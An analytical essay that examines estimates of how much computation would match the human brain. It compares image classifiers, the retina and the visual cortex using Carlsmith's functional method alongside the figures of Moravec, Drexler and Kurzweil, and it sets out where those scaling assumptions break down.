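# Could a system 1000 times larger than an image network match the human brain?

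## The argument and its premises

Several writers on artificial intelligence have tried to estimate how large a neural network would have to be to match the human brain. One approach starts from a part of the brain that machines already seem to match. Some networks can name the object in a photograph with close to human accuracy on the standard test. People do this mainly with the visual cortex, a region at the back of the brain. If such a network does about a thousandth of what the brain does, the argument goes, a network a thousand times larger could do everything the brain does.

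The figure of 1000 is a round number. Published estimates start from different networks and different pieces of nervous tissue, and arrive at different multipliers. They all use what Carlsmith (2020) calls the "functional method" in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The method is to find a part of the brain whose function an artificial system can approximate, work out how much computation that system uses, and scale up to the whole brain.

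A comparison by function estimates the brain's computing capacity by taking the computation a machine needs to do the job of one brain region and scaling it up to the whole brain. This avoids having to count the brain's components and multiply by how often each one acts, a method that requires deciding which components matter and can be far off if that decision is wrong. Carlsmith tries the component count on the V100 graphics chip, whose capacity is known. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second, so counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Its real capacity is about 10^14, so the count is too high by a factor of 200,000. A comparison by function still requires knowing what the brain region does and how much of that the machine can do. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number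 of neurons at a time, and outside the sensory and motor periphery they mostly do not know what task a given circuit performs.

### Networks and what they cost

A typical image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of 224 by 224 points with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers, and outputs a score for each of 1,000 categories. It computes these scores through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, and passes on the sum after a small adjustment, such as replacing any negative result with zero. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. To set the parameters, engineers run labelled pictures through the network, and a training procedure shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Image systems that generate pictures from text also consist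 of layers and parameters.

Two measures of a network's size are its number of parameters and the computation needed to run it. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image classifier, needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify one picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate.

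Parameters and FLOP need not rise together. The LessWrong post *estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition* reports that CoAtNet-7, a much larger classifier, has 2.5 billion parameters and uses about 2,600 billion FLOP per picture. That is roughly a thousand operations per parameter, which is possible because such a network applies the same weights at many places in the picture. A connection in the brain is fixed in place and cannot serve the whole visual field in this way. "A thousand times larger" is therefore ambiguous, and a multiplier calculated in parameters need not hold for FLOP/s.

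Running a network also takes far less computation than training it. According to figures Carlsmith cites, the classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) imagined large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, that would process the training material once so that every robot could carry a copy of the result. But the multiplier in the argument applies to the size of the network or the computation needed to run it, and doesn't specify how much computation training would take. If one pass through ResNet-152 took a thousand times as much computation, just repeating the old training, with the same pictures and the same number of passes, would take about 10^22 FLOP.

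A computer can run short of memory or communication capacity as well as arithmetic. Storing the connection strengths in Eugene Izhikevich's large brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory, which he did not have, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and communication, and warns that his FLOP/s figures therefore do not show which actual computers could do the job.

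### The parts of the brain that the argument compares

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons. A neuron collects signals through its branches and, when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels down a long fibre to the synapses, the junctions where the neuron meets other cells. There it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect changes with experience, which is why people compare a synapse with a parameter. The comparison is loose, because a parameter in a finished classifier is a single fixed number, whereas a synapse is a chemical system that keeps changing, over periods from fractions of a second to years. Estimates of the number of synapses in the brain range from 10^14 to 10^15.

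Visual signals start in the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, by Moravec's count, and sends its output through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in light, over space or time, in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs do similar edge and motion detection, so Moravec took the retina as "a rough conversion factor" between nerve tissue and computer instructions.

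Signals from the retina pass through a relay station deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, where many neurons respond to lines and edges at particular angles. Further areas, including V2 to V5, respond to features such as colour, curvature and motion. Together with V1, these areas form the visual cortex.

The visual cortex is part of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, whose other regions are involved in hearing, touch, movement, language and planning. The cerebral cortex makes up about 80% of the brain's mass but holds only about 16 billion of its neurons. Most of the rest, about 69 billion, are in the cerebellum, which lies at the lower back of the brain, makes up only a tenth of its mass and is best known for helping to control movement. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) notes that the mouse cerebellum also has more neurons than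 the whole cortex, and that neuroscientists still know relatively little about what the cerebellum does.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The image system does the work of a reference region, that is, of the piece of the nervous system with which somebody compares it.
2. That region is a known share of the brain.
3. The rest of the brain needs about as much computing per unit (per neuron, say, or per gram) as the region does.
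4. A system with the resulting total, reached by enlarging the network, would do what the brain does.

The claim that the image system does everything the brain region does runs into problems when applied. *Estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition* compared CoAtNet-7 with V1, leaving out the later visual areas to exclude processes that no current algorithm covered. After collecting most of the data, its author noticed how much the visual cortex does besides recognising still images, and conceded that the assumption that the algorithm fully covers the region "doesn't hold up".

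A defender of the argument can instead claim that the image system performs only some fraction of the region's work, called the task coverage. If a network performs 1% of the work, then all of the work should take a hundred times the network's compute. The calculation then also assumes that each percent of the remaining work takes about as much compute as the 1% already done. There may also be no such fraction. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and he worries that even "at least a millionth" might not be a sensible answer.

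Comparing sizes also can't show how much of the visual cortex's work vision networks do. *Surprising parameter efficiency vision models* (2023) estimates that the visual cortex has the equivalent of 100 billion parameters or more, about a hundred times as many as the best vision networks of the time had. This gap could mean that those networks did about a hundredth of the region's work, or that they did a larger share with surprisingly few parameters. The essay leans towards the second explanation, as its title suggests, but only examining the tasks themselves could decide between the two.

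The region's share of the brain depends on the unit of measurement. The LessWrong post puts V1 at about 1% of the brain's volume but 0.3% of its neurons, roughly a threefold difference. For the visual cortex as a whole, Carlsmith found no good neuron count and used a range of 1 to 10 billion. An illustrative count of 5 billion would be about 6% of all the neurons in the brain, but about 31% of those in the cerebral cortex. The larger percentage is more appropriate if the cerebellum's many tiny cells each do little computing. Even for the retina, among the best understood pieces of nervous tissue, published weights differ by a factor of twenty, from 0.02 to 0.4 grams.

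The third premise, the uniformity assumption, is that other brain regions need about as much computing per neuron as the visual cortex. The argument uses it to extend a comparison between a machine and the visual cortex to regions that nobody has compared with a machine. Those regions might need more computing per neuron or less.

### The formula

The first three premises combine into one line:

R = r × q / (v × f)

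Here r is the resources of the image system, in parameters or FLOP/s, and R is the total for the whole brain in the same unit. The region's share of the brain is v, and the task coverage is f. The computing that a unit of other brain tissue requires, relative to a unit of the region, is q. The uniformity assumption is that q = 1.

Dividing r by f gives the cost of all the region's work. Dividing that by v gives the cost of a whole brain made of similar tissue, and multiplying by q corrects for the difference between the region and everything else. (Strictly, the correction should leave out the region itself, but this matters little when the region is small. With v at 10%, f at 1% and q at 10, the exact multiplier is 9,100 and the formula gives 10,000.)

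Suppose the reference region is a tenth of the brain, the image system does a hundredth of the region's work, and q is 1. Then v × f is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and the scale factor, which is the ratio of R to r, is 1,000. These values are illustrative. They make the factor come out at 1,000, but nobody has measured the coverage or q. V1, with 0.3% of the neurons, gives the same factor if the network does a third of its work. Two people can therefore agree on the scale factor while disagreeing about the values used to calculate it.

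The scale factor is a product of estimates, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the result tenfold. The factor rises from 1,000 to 10,000 if the region is 1% of the brain instead of 10%, and falls from 1,000 to 100 if the network does a tenth of the region's work instead of a hundredth.

### Enough computing, and a system that uses it

Two different conclusions are often stated in the same words. The budget claim is that a given amount of computing would be enough to match the brain if one had the right program. The capability claim is that a network enlarged to that amount would do what the brain does. The first three premises bear only on the budget claim. The capability claim also requires the fourth, which no measurement of brain tissue can establish.

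Carlsmith makes only the budget claim. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". By a task he means a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. He sets aside whether a system that could do all this would be conscious. If a task also requires a body, he counts only the brain's contribution.

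In his analogy, someone wants to build a bridge out of bricks and can learn only from an old steel one. By working out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel, the builder might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough. The minimum could be far lower, because the old bridge may not have been efficient. A compute budget based on the brain could likewise be far above the minimum. For example, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in the head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it in a single FLOP. One can take the analogy further than he does, since someone who has counted the bricks correctly may still have no idea how to build the bridge.

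Carlsmith distinguishes the computing a task requires if any program is allowed from the computing it requires under "findability constraints", when the program must be one that a realistic training process or engineering effort could produce. Unlike the budget claim, the capability claim depends entirely on findability. It assumes that training an enlarged image network, probably in much the way engineers trained the small one, would find a program with the brain's abilities.

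There is a reasonable case that the gap between the two claims is narrower than this suggests. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", because he thought hardware was the main thing holding the field back. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. With enough of both, a lack of ideas about how the brain works might matter less than it seems to. But this argument depends on what training can find, so it needs evidence about training, which neuron counts and the formula don't provide.

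Enough computing power does not guarantee a working program, as the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* illustrates. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At the most generous rate Carlsmith allows for a neuron's firing decisions, a million FLOP/s each, all 302 would need about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a single V100 provides. Yet as of 2020 no one had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. The modellers were trying to reproduce a particular nervous system rather than train a network to perform well, so the worm is weak evidence about what training could achieve.

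## How the thousandfold figure is calculated

### Starting from the retina

Moravec counted one edge or movement signal for each of the optic nerve's million fibres, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to find one edge or movement. He multiplied 10^6 signals by 100 instructions and by ten repetitions a second to get 10^9 instructions per second for the retina, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He therefore put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

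In the formula, r is 10^9, v is one in 100,000, and f and q are both 1, which means that the robot program does everything the retina does and that other brain tissue needs as much computing for its size as the retina.

Moravec rounded up to get 100,000. Two years later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) scaled by weight instead. He put a gram of nervous tissue at 50,000 MIPS, which is consistent with 1,000 MIPS for a retina weighing 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain then needs 75 million MIPS, 75,000 times the retina's figure, and he described the total as almost 100 million. He also gave a looser count of the instructions for each detection, "a few hundred" instead of 100, which could raise the MIPS figures severalfold. He called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

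Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he raised his estimate of the brain's total computing power twice. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up an estimate for the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. For his 1998 book he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. He used the same retina figure, 10^9, both times, so the last tenfold increase came entirely from scaling by volume rather than neuron count.

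Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons, Moravec's count, gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand finely timed pulses in a second. He meant the figure for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of the same book, Moravec (1998) concludes that a computer with 100 million MIPS of processing power "may be programmed" to think like a human.

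He also found some support in memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is roughly the ratio computers had kept throughout their history. This match is weak evidence about brains. The byte per synapse was a guess, and he himself attributed the computers' ratio to customers' dislike of machines that are short of memory or slow.

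The retina does more than detect edges and movement. Carlsmith lists several other computations that neuroscientists have found there. The retina can anticipate where a moving object is going and signal when an expected flash doesn't occur. It also adapts to the level of light and can suppress vision while the eye jumps between points. So the true f for Moravec's programs is below 1, and his figure for the retina should go up by some unknown amount.

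Newer models suggest that the amount is much larger. Several groups have trained neural networks to predict the signals of ganglion cells, the retinal neurons whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates how much computation two of these networks use. One, trained on salamander cells, uses about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s if it predicts 2,500 cells at once. That is about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a million cells. The other, trained on primate cells, does about 10^5 operations for every 0.83 milliseconds of activity. If those operations cover only one cell, a whole retina needs about 10^14 FLOP/s. These totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's.

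The computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share a network, because most of the computation is in the first layer, which all the cells can use. In a typical experiment, the salamander network predicts the responses of only five to fifteen cells, using about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Scaling up from that figure would add another factor of 200.

Carlsmith multiplies each retina figure by factors ranging from 1,000 to a million, depending on the unit. Moravec's figure gives between 10^12 and 10^15 for the whole brain, and the two networks give between 10^16 and 10^20. He treats the higher results as weak evidence. He would be surprised if the functions Moravec left out took 10,000 or 100,000 times as much computation as the ones he included, and he suspects that the networks are larger than the job requires. The salamander network processes a black-and-white picture of 50 by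 50 pixels, yet it uses about twice as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 uses to classify ten much larger colour pictures a second. Predicting a cell's exact spikes is also more demanding than finding edges, which may explain part of the gap.

### Starting from an image classifier

Drexler (2019) calculates a factor of 1,000 in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compares the brain with Inception, a Google image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. The visual cortex makes up more than 10% of the brain, and Drexler supposes that the equivalent of 1% of the visual cortex could do what Inception does. That is about a thousandth of the brain, so the whole brain would correspond to about 10^13 FLOP/s.

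The 1% is Drexler's judgement of the ratio between the neural activity a neural system would hypothetically use to perform the machine's task and the activity of the whole brain at the same moment. He leaves out the formation of long-term memories. Nobody can measure this ratio because, as Drexler points out, no actual neural system performs the machine's task, so he invites readers to use their own values. For the early stages of vision that most resemble a classifier's, he finds it hard to argue for more than a tenth of the brain's activity or less than a thousandth. Those limits correspond to factors of 10 and 1,000, so the thousandfold figure is at the cautious end of his range, which gives the highest estimate of the brain's power.

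He repeats the exercise for other tasks:

- Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler sets this against a tenth of a region that makes up 1% of the brain, so the factor is again 1,000 and the brain comes to 10^12 FLOP/s.
- Google's translation system needs about 10^11 FLOP/s for one sentence a second. He supposes that people use about 1% of the brain's activity on the same level of work, leaving out any deeper understanding of the text. The factor is then 100 and the brain comes to 10^13.

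Drexler uses Moravec's result as a cross-check. It comes to 10^14 if one instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, but Drexler would reduce it to below 10^13 because he presumes that most brain tissue is less active per unit of volume than a working retina.

Drexler concludes only that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1 PFLOP/s, probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. Such a machine cost about $150,000 in 2017. The 1 PFLOP/s figure is well above the separate estimates, and this margin supports his conclusion better than any single estimate does. The comparison with Inception would imply more than 1 PFLOP/s only if the network's work corresponded to less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain, or a ten-thousandth of the visual cortex. Drexler thinks fractions that small are implausible, especially if they have to hold across many tasks.

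The margin protects Drexler's conclusion if the 1% is too high, but not if Carlsmith's wheelbarrow comparison is right and there is no meaningful fraction to estimate. The agreement between tasks is also weaker support than it looks, because Drexler makes the same kind of judgement each time. Someone who thinks he gives the classifier too much credit will probably think the same about the translator.

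The estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s is about what one high-end gaming card delivered in 2017. Nobody made such a card do what a brain does. The estimate may be far too low, or the card may only have lacked the right program. The calculation doesn't show which, and Drexler's claim about human-level performance applies only "given suitable software".

Carlsmith reports another thousandfold estimate, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 2005. Kurzweil started from a simulation of how the auditory system locates sounds, which needed about 10^11 calculations per second. He attributed this task to 0.1% of the brain, so multiplying by 1,000 gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith did not try to vet Kurzweil's figure or Drexler's.

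### Allowing for the network's shortcomings

Unlike Drexler, Carlsmith corrects for the fact that a classifier can match people on the standard test and still do worse on unfamiliar photographs. Classifying as well as a person may therefore take more compute than running the classifier. He has to guess both what percentage of the visual cortex's capacity goes into work like image classification and how much more compute a fully human-level classifier would need than EfficientNet-B2. He again starts from 10^10 FLOP/s.

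At the low end, he assumes that image classification uses 10% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. He also scales up the network tenfold, roughly the ratio of the million ganglion cells that supply the brain to the 150,000 numbers the network takes in. The total factor is therefore 1,000 to 10,000, which puts the brain at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

His middle case uses 1% of the visual cortex and a hundredfold increase in computation, which gives a factor of 100,000 to a million. Replacing EfficientNet-B2 with BiT-L, a classifier that performs better on everyday photographs unlike those in its training set, requires about the same increase. His high case uses 1% of V1 alone and a thousandfold increase, a number he admits to having "pulled" out of thin air, which gives a factor of 3 million to 30 million.

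A factor of 1,000 is therefore the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It assumes that the visual cortex has a tenth of the brain's neurons, that classification takes up a tenth of the visual cortex, and that a tenfold increase is enough for human-level performance. The middle case is at least a hundred times higher. Using a different visual task would raise the results further. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates several objects in one picture, needs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per picture, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2.

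Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up" and gives more weight to his mechanistic estimate, which is based on what the brain's parts do. That estimate assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second through each synapse, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His main doubts about the functional method concern what the visual cortex is doing, how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain, and how much computation it would take to fully reproduce the functions of the visual cortex or the retina.

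He still takes the comparison as a weak sign that his mechanistic range isn't far too low, because the whole-brain figure would rise well above 10^17 only if a network covering just 1% of V1 needed a thousand times the computation of EfficientNet-B2. His classifier estimates run from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, which is nearly the same as the mechanistic range. But there is so much freedom in choosing the inputs that this agreement hardly counts as confirmation.

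The LessWrong post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* uses a classifier that needs much more compute and compares it with a smaller brain region, V1. The post puts V1 at 280 million neurons, so the whole brain, with 86 billion, has 307 times as many. CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per picture, or 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, and multiplying by 307 gives 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The post describes the exercise as playing around with rough numbers. The estimate doesn't account for work that V1 does and the classifier doesn't.

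The neuron count may be too low as well. It matches a 1995 estimate of 140 million neurons in each half of V1, but based on more recent counts in chimpanzees, Carlsmith suspects the number could be up to ten times higher. If V1 has 3 billion neurons, the factor falls from 307 to 29, and matching the brain takes only about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

The post also gives a figure for training, 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which doesn't follow from its inputs. Training CoAtNet-7 took 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the author spreads over 18 years of human life, or about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds. That gives 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 307 gives 1.1 × 10^17, about double the post's figure. The error matters little in an estimate this rough. A more serious problem is the assumption that training compute grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

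The choice of classifier has a larger effect than any of these corrections. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2, though both do the same basic job of naming what is in a still picture. With EfficientNet-B2 instead of CoAtNet-7, the post's method would give the brain about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s rather than 8 × 10^15. The meaning of "a thousand times larger" also depends on the classifier, since a thousand times EfficientNet-B2 is 10^13 FLOP/s and a thousand times CoAtNet-7 is 2.6 × 10^16.

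### Neurons, grams and synapses

Even with the network and the region fixed, the factor depends on what one measures. The brain has about 860 times as many neurons as the retina's roughly 100 million, or 1,000 times as many with Moravec's round figure of 100 billion. Leaving out the retina's light-sensitive cells reduces its count to some tens of millions and raises the factor to several thousand. By weight, the factor is 75,000 if the retina weighs 0.02 grams and 3,750 if it weighs 0.4 grams. Carlsmith also gives factors of about 4,000 by energy use and 100,000 to a million by synapses. Moravec's 1,000 MIPS could therefore imply anything from about 10^12 to 10^15 instructions per second for the brain, even if people agree on what the retina does and how much computing a robot program needs.

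For V1, the factor is 307 by neurons but 100 by volume, since V1 takes up about 1% of the brain. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* puts V1's power use at 0.18 watts, which gives a factor of about 110 if the whole brain uses 20 watts. Switching from neurons to volume lowers the estimate based on V1 from 8 × 10^15 to 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s but raises the one based on the retina, so neither unit is always the cautious choice. The retina's neurons are small and tightly packed, so it has a larger share of the brain's neurons than of its volume. V1's share of the neurons is low mainly because the cerebellum has so many.

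Moravec and Anders Sandberg, who has studied whole-brain simulation, argued about this in 1998. According to Carlsmith, Sandberg objected that tissues with different structures and constraints can't be compared by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the brain can shrink its neurons while using the same total energy and materials. On this view, a cubic millimetre packed with small neurons may do no more computing than one with a few large ones.

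The right unit would be the one for which the uniformity assumption holds. If every neuron does a similar amount of computing, that unit is the neuron. If computing depends on energy and material, volume or power is better. Choosing between them would require measuring how much computing different tissues do.

### Parameters and weight sharing

A thousandfold increase falls much further short of the brain when size is measured in parameters. The original version of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, has 890 million parameters. A network 1,000 times larger would have about 0.9 trillion, while the brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. If one parameter corresponds to one synapse, Stable Diffusion would have to be about 110,000 to 1.1 million times larger to match the brain's synapse count.

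One reason for the difference is weight sharing. Many image networks use convolutions, which apply a small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture to detect one pattern. A filter that covers 3 by 3 points with three colour values each has 27 weights. The computer applies the same 27 weights at each of the roughly 50,000 positions in a picture of 224 by 224 points, which takes about 1.35 million multiplications. To detect the same pattern everywhere at once, the brain needs a separate copy of the circuit for each position, which adds up to about 1.35 million connections, compared with the 27 weights stored in the network.

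At ten pictures a second, CoAtNet-7 performs about 10,000 operations per second for each parameter, whereas on Carlsmith's figures an average synapse passes on at most about one spike a second. If CoAtNet-7 were a thousand times larger and its computation grew in proportion, it would have 2.5 trillion parameters, at most a fortieth of the number of synapses in the brain. It would use 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 26 times the amount Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough to match the brain. So it would be much too small judged by its parameters, but more than large enough judged by its computation.

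The essay on the surprising parameter efficiency of vision models tries to explain why those models are a hundred times smaller than the visual cortex. Its author finds this puzzling because he thinks Stable Diffusion's pictures surpass almost anyone's mental imagery. Weight sharing could account for some of the gap, because much of the early visual system seems to consist of simple filters copied for different parts of the scene. Stable Diffusion also makes each picture in many passes through the same parameters, so it may need fewer parameters but more computation.

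The author doubts that weight sharing is the whole explanation, since newer image models rely less on convolutions. This doubt seems weaker than it first appears, because those models usually divide a picture into patches and apply the same weights to every patch, which is also weight sharing. A better reason for caution is that sharing weights saves most in the early stages, where a network looks for small patterns at many positions. Later stages deal with larger parts of the picture and have fewer positions to cover.

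The hundredfold gap is uncertain. In an earlier essay on the scale of the brain, the same author estimated that the visual cortex has 3 to 5 billion neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 3 to 5 trillion parameters. That is 3,000 to 6,000 times the size of Stable Diffusion. The earlier essay put the whole brain at 10 to 30 trillion parameters, which is 11,000 to 34,000 times the size of Stable Diffusion.

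If weight sharing explains most of the gap, then the number of synapses overstates what a computer would have to store, and 0.9 trillion parameters might be closer to enough than it looks. It would be risky to reduce the estimate for the whole brain in the same way, though. The two essays report no comparable gap for language, where the largest models had roughly as many parameters as the brain's language areas have synapses. One possible reason is that words arrive one after another, so the brain can reuse the same synapses for each word, as a computer reuses its weights. It may not be able to do this for a visual scene, which reaches the eye all at once.

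### The estimates side by side

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published figures, found estimates of the brain's computing power from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The highest come from methods not used in the table below, including proposals to simulate the brain's cells or chemistry in detail. The results in the table start from the function of one part of the brain, except for the last row, which compares parameters with synapses. The results count one computer instruction as one FLOP, and Carlsmith's factors for the classifier include his allowance for bringing it up to human level.

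| Estimate | Starting figure | Unit or basis for scaling | Factor | Whole-brain result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina, mid-1980s | 10^9 FLOP/s | Neurons | 10,000 | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Moravec, retina, 1998 | 10^9 FLOP/s | Volume | 100,000 | 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Drexler, Inception | 10^10 FLOP/s | Assumed share of neural activity | 1,000 | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Drexler, speech recognition | 10^9 FLOP/s | Assumed share of neural activity | 1,000 | 10^12 FLOP/s |
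| Drexler, translation | 10^11 FLOP/s | Assumed share of neural activity | 100 | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Kurzweil, locating sounds | 10^11 FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | 1,000 | 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith, networks that predict retinal cells | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s | Several, from neurons to synapses | 1,000 to 1 million | 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith, EfficientNet-B2, low | 10^10 FLOP/s | Neurons and assumed share | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s |
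| Carlsmith, EfficientNet-B2, middle | 10^10 FLOP/s | Neurons and assumed share | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith, EfficientNet-B2, high | 10^10 FLOP/s | Neurons and assumed share | 3 million to 30 million | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| CoAtNet-7 and V1 | 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s | Neurons | 307 | 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| CoAtNet-7 and V1, rescaled | 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s | Volume | 100 | 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
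| Stable Diffusion, matched to synapses | 890 million parameters | Synapses | 110,000 to 1.1 million | 10^14 to 10^15 parameters |

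## How much of the visual cortex's work an image system does

The argument's first premise requires that a classifier's job, naming what is in one still picture, be all of the reference region's work or a known fraction of it. Vision scientists can list many other tasks the visual cortex performs, but they have much more trouble estimating how much of its work is naming objects.

### What the visual cortex does besides naming objects

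Carlsmith discussed the comparison with the vision scientist Kate Storrs, whose answers appear in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020*. She called naming the main object in an image "a tiny portion of what the visual system can do". She described the core of vision as understanding the world as a three-dimensional space that people can move through, containing objects with particular orientations, materials and depths, and seeing what they could do with each object.

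A still-image classifier does none of the following, which people do all day:

- They see motion, and V1 even fills in gaps in it. In a brain-scanning experiment that Carlsmith cites, a striped pattern appeared to rotate, and activity in V1 matched an intermediate angle that had never been on the screen.
- They judge how far away things are and how surfaces slant.
- They join glimpses together. The eye jumps from point to point, and the brain assembles the partly blurred fragments into one stable scene.
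- They separate objects from the background by working out which edges belong together and which object lies in front.
- They keep track of things that pass out of sight, such as a ball that rolls behind a sofa.
- They guide their hands. Picking up a cup requires its position, its size and the angle of its handle, but not its name.
- They learn from what they see. Neurons in the visual cortex change their responses with experience.

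The visual cortex doesn't do all of this alone. Guiding a hand also takes regions that control movement, and *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* suggests that the three-dimensional model of a scene may lie outside V1. If a classifier is compared with V1, it shouldn't be penalised for not doing work that happens elsewhere in the brain. But a classifier that names objects also does work that V1 doesn't, because recognising whole objects depends on areas much further along the visual pathway.

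The post also treats the classifier's lower resolution as a shortcoming. The eye has 120 million rods, the cells that work in dim light, while the classifier takes in about a quarter of a million pixels. This comparison overstates the gap for the cortex, because the retina condenses its signals into a million optic nerve fibres before they leave the eye. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each contains about 790,000 numbers, which is close to the number of fibres. The remaining difference is that the fibres carry new signals all the time, while the classifier gets one picture.

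Some activity in the visual cortex has little to do with the image. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements, and their response to identical landmarks changes with the mouse's estimate of where it is in a virtual maze. Carlsmith also describes recordings from 307 neurons in monkey V1, where the picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. Storrs mentioned that 20 to 30% of V1 neurons don't appear to respond to visual input. If those neurons do something other than vision, even a machine that matched human vision perfectly would cover only 70 to 80% of what V1 does.

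That correction is small, but comparing by function has a larger problem. It fits best with the traditional view that each brain region specialises in one kind of task, and a number of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought this view was inaccurate.

### Putting a number on the share

Storrs told Open Philanthropy that it is hard to say how much of the visual system's work an image-recognition network does. The network may receive far less information than the eye does, and it performs a more limited task. A model comparable to the visual system would have to perform a wider range of tasks, which suggested to her that it would need to be more powerful, though she didn't say by how much.

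No part of the visual cortex does only image classification, so Carlsmith defines the share as the fraction of a region's processing capacity used for such tasks while a person performs them. He suggests the percentage of spikes, or of the energy used for signalling, as a loose guide. His guesses are 10% of the visual cortex, 1% of it and, at the low end, 1% of V1. The lowest neuron counts for both regions would make that last guess 0.3% of the visual cortex.

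If the visual cortex is again a tenth of the brain and q is 1, a share of 10% gives a scale factor of 100, 1% (also Drexler's figure) gives 1,000, and 0.3% gives about 3,300. The guess about this share can therefore change the answer by a factor of 33, before including Carlsmith's separate allowance for bringing the classifier up to human level.

Carlsmith looked for a measurement on which to base the share of the visual cortex's work that an image system does. In about half the V1 neurons in the monkey recordings, the picture explained an average of 28% of the variation in firing, and networks trained to recognise objects could account for about half of that. Multiplying a half by 28% by a half gives 7%, which would make the factor about 140. This calculation assumes that the share of the variation a network can predict equals the share of the work it does, and there is no good reason to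 think so.

He has a better argument against very small shares. Researchers using brain scanners and recordings of spikes keep finding parallels between the features that classifiers detect and those the visual cortex responds to. If classification took up only a millionth of the visual cortex's capacity, such coarse tools would probably have missed these parallels. The argument assumes that the share is a meaningful quantity, which Carlsmith doubts.

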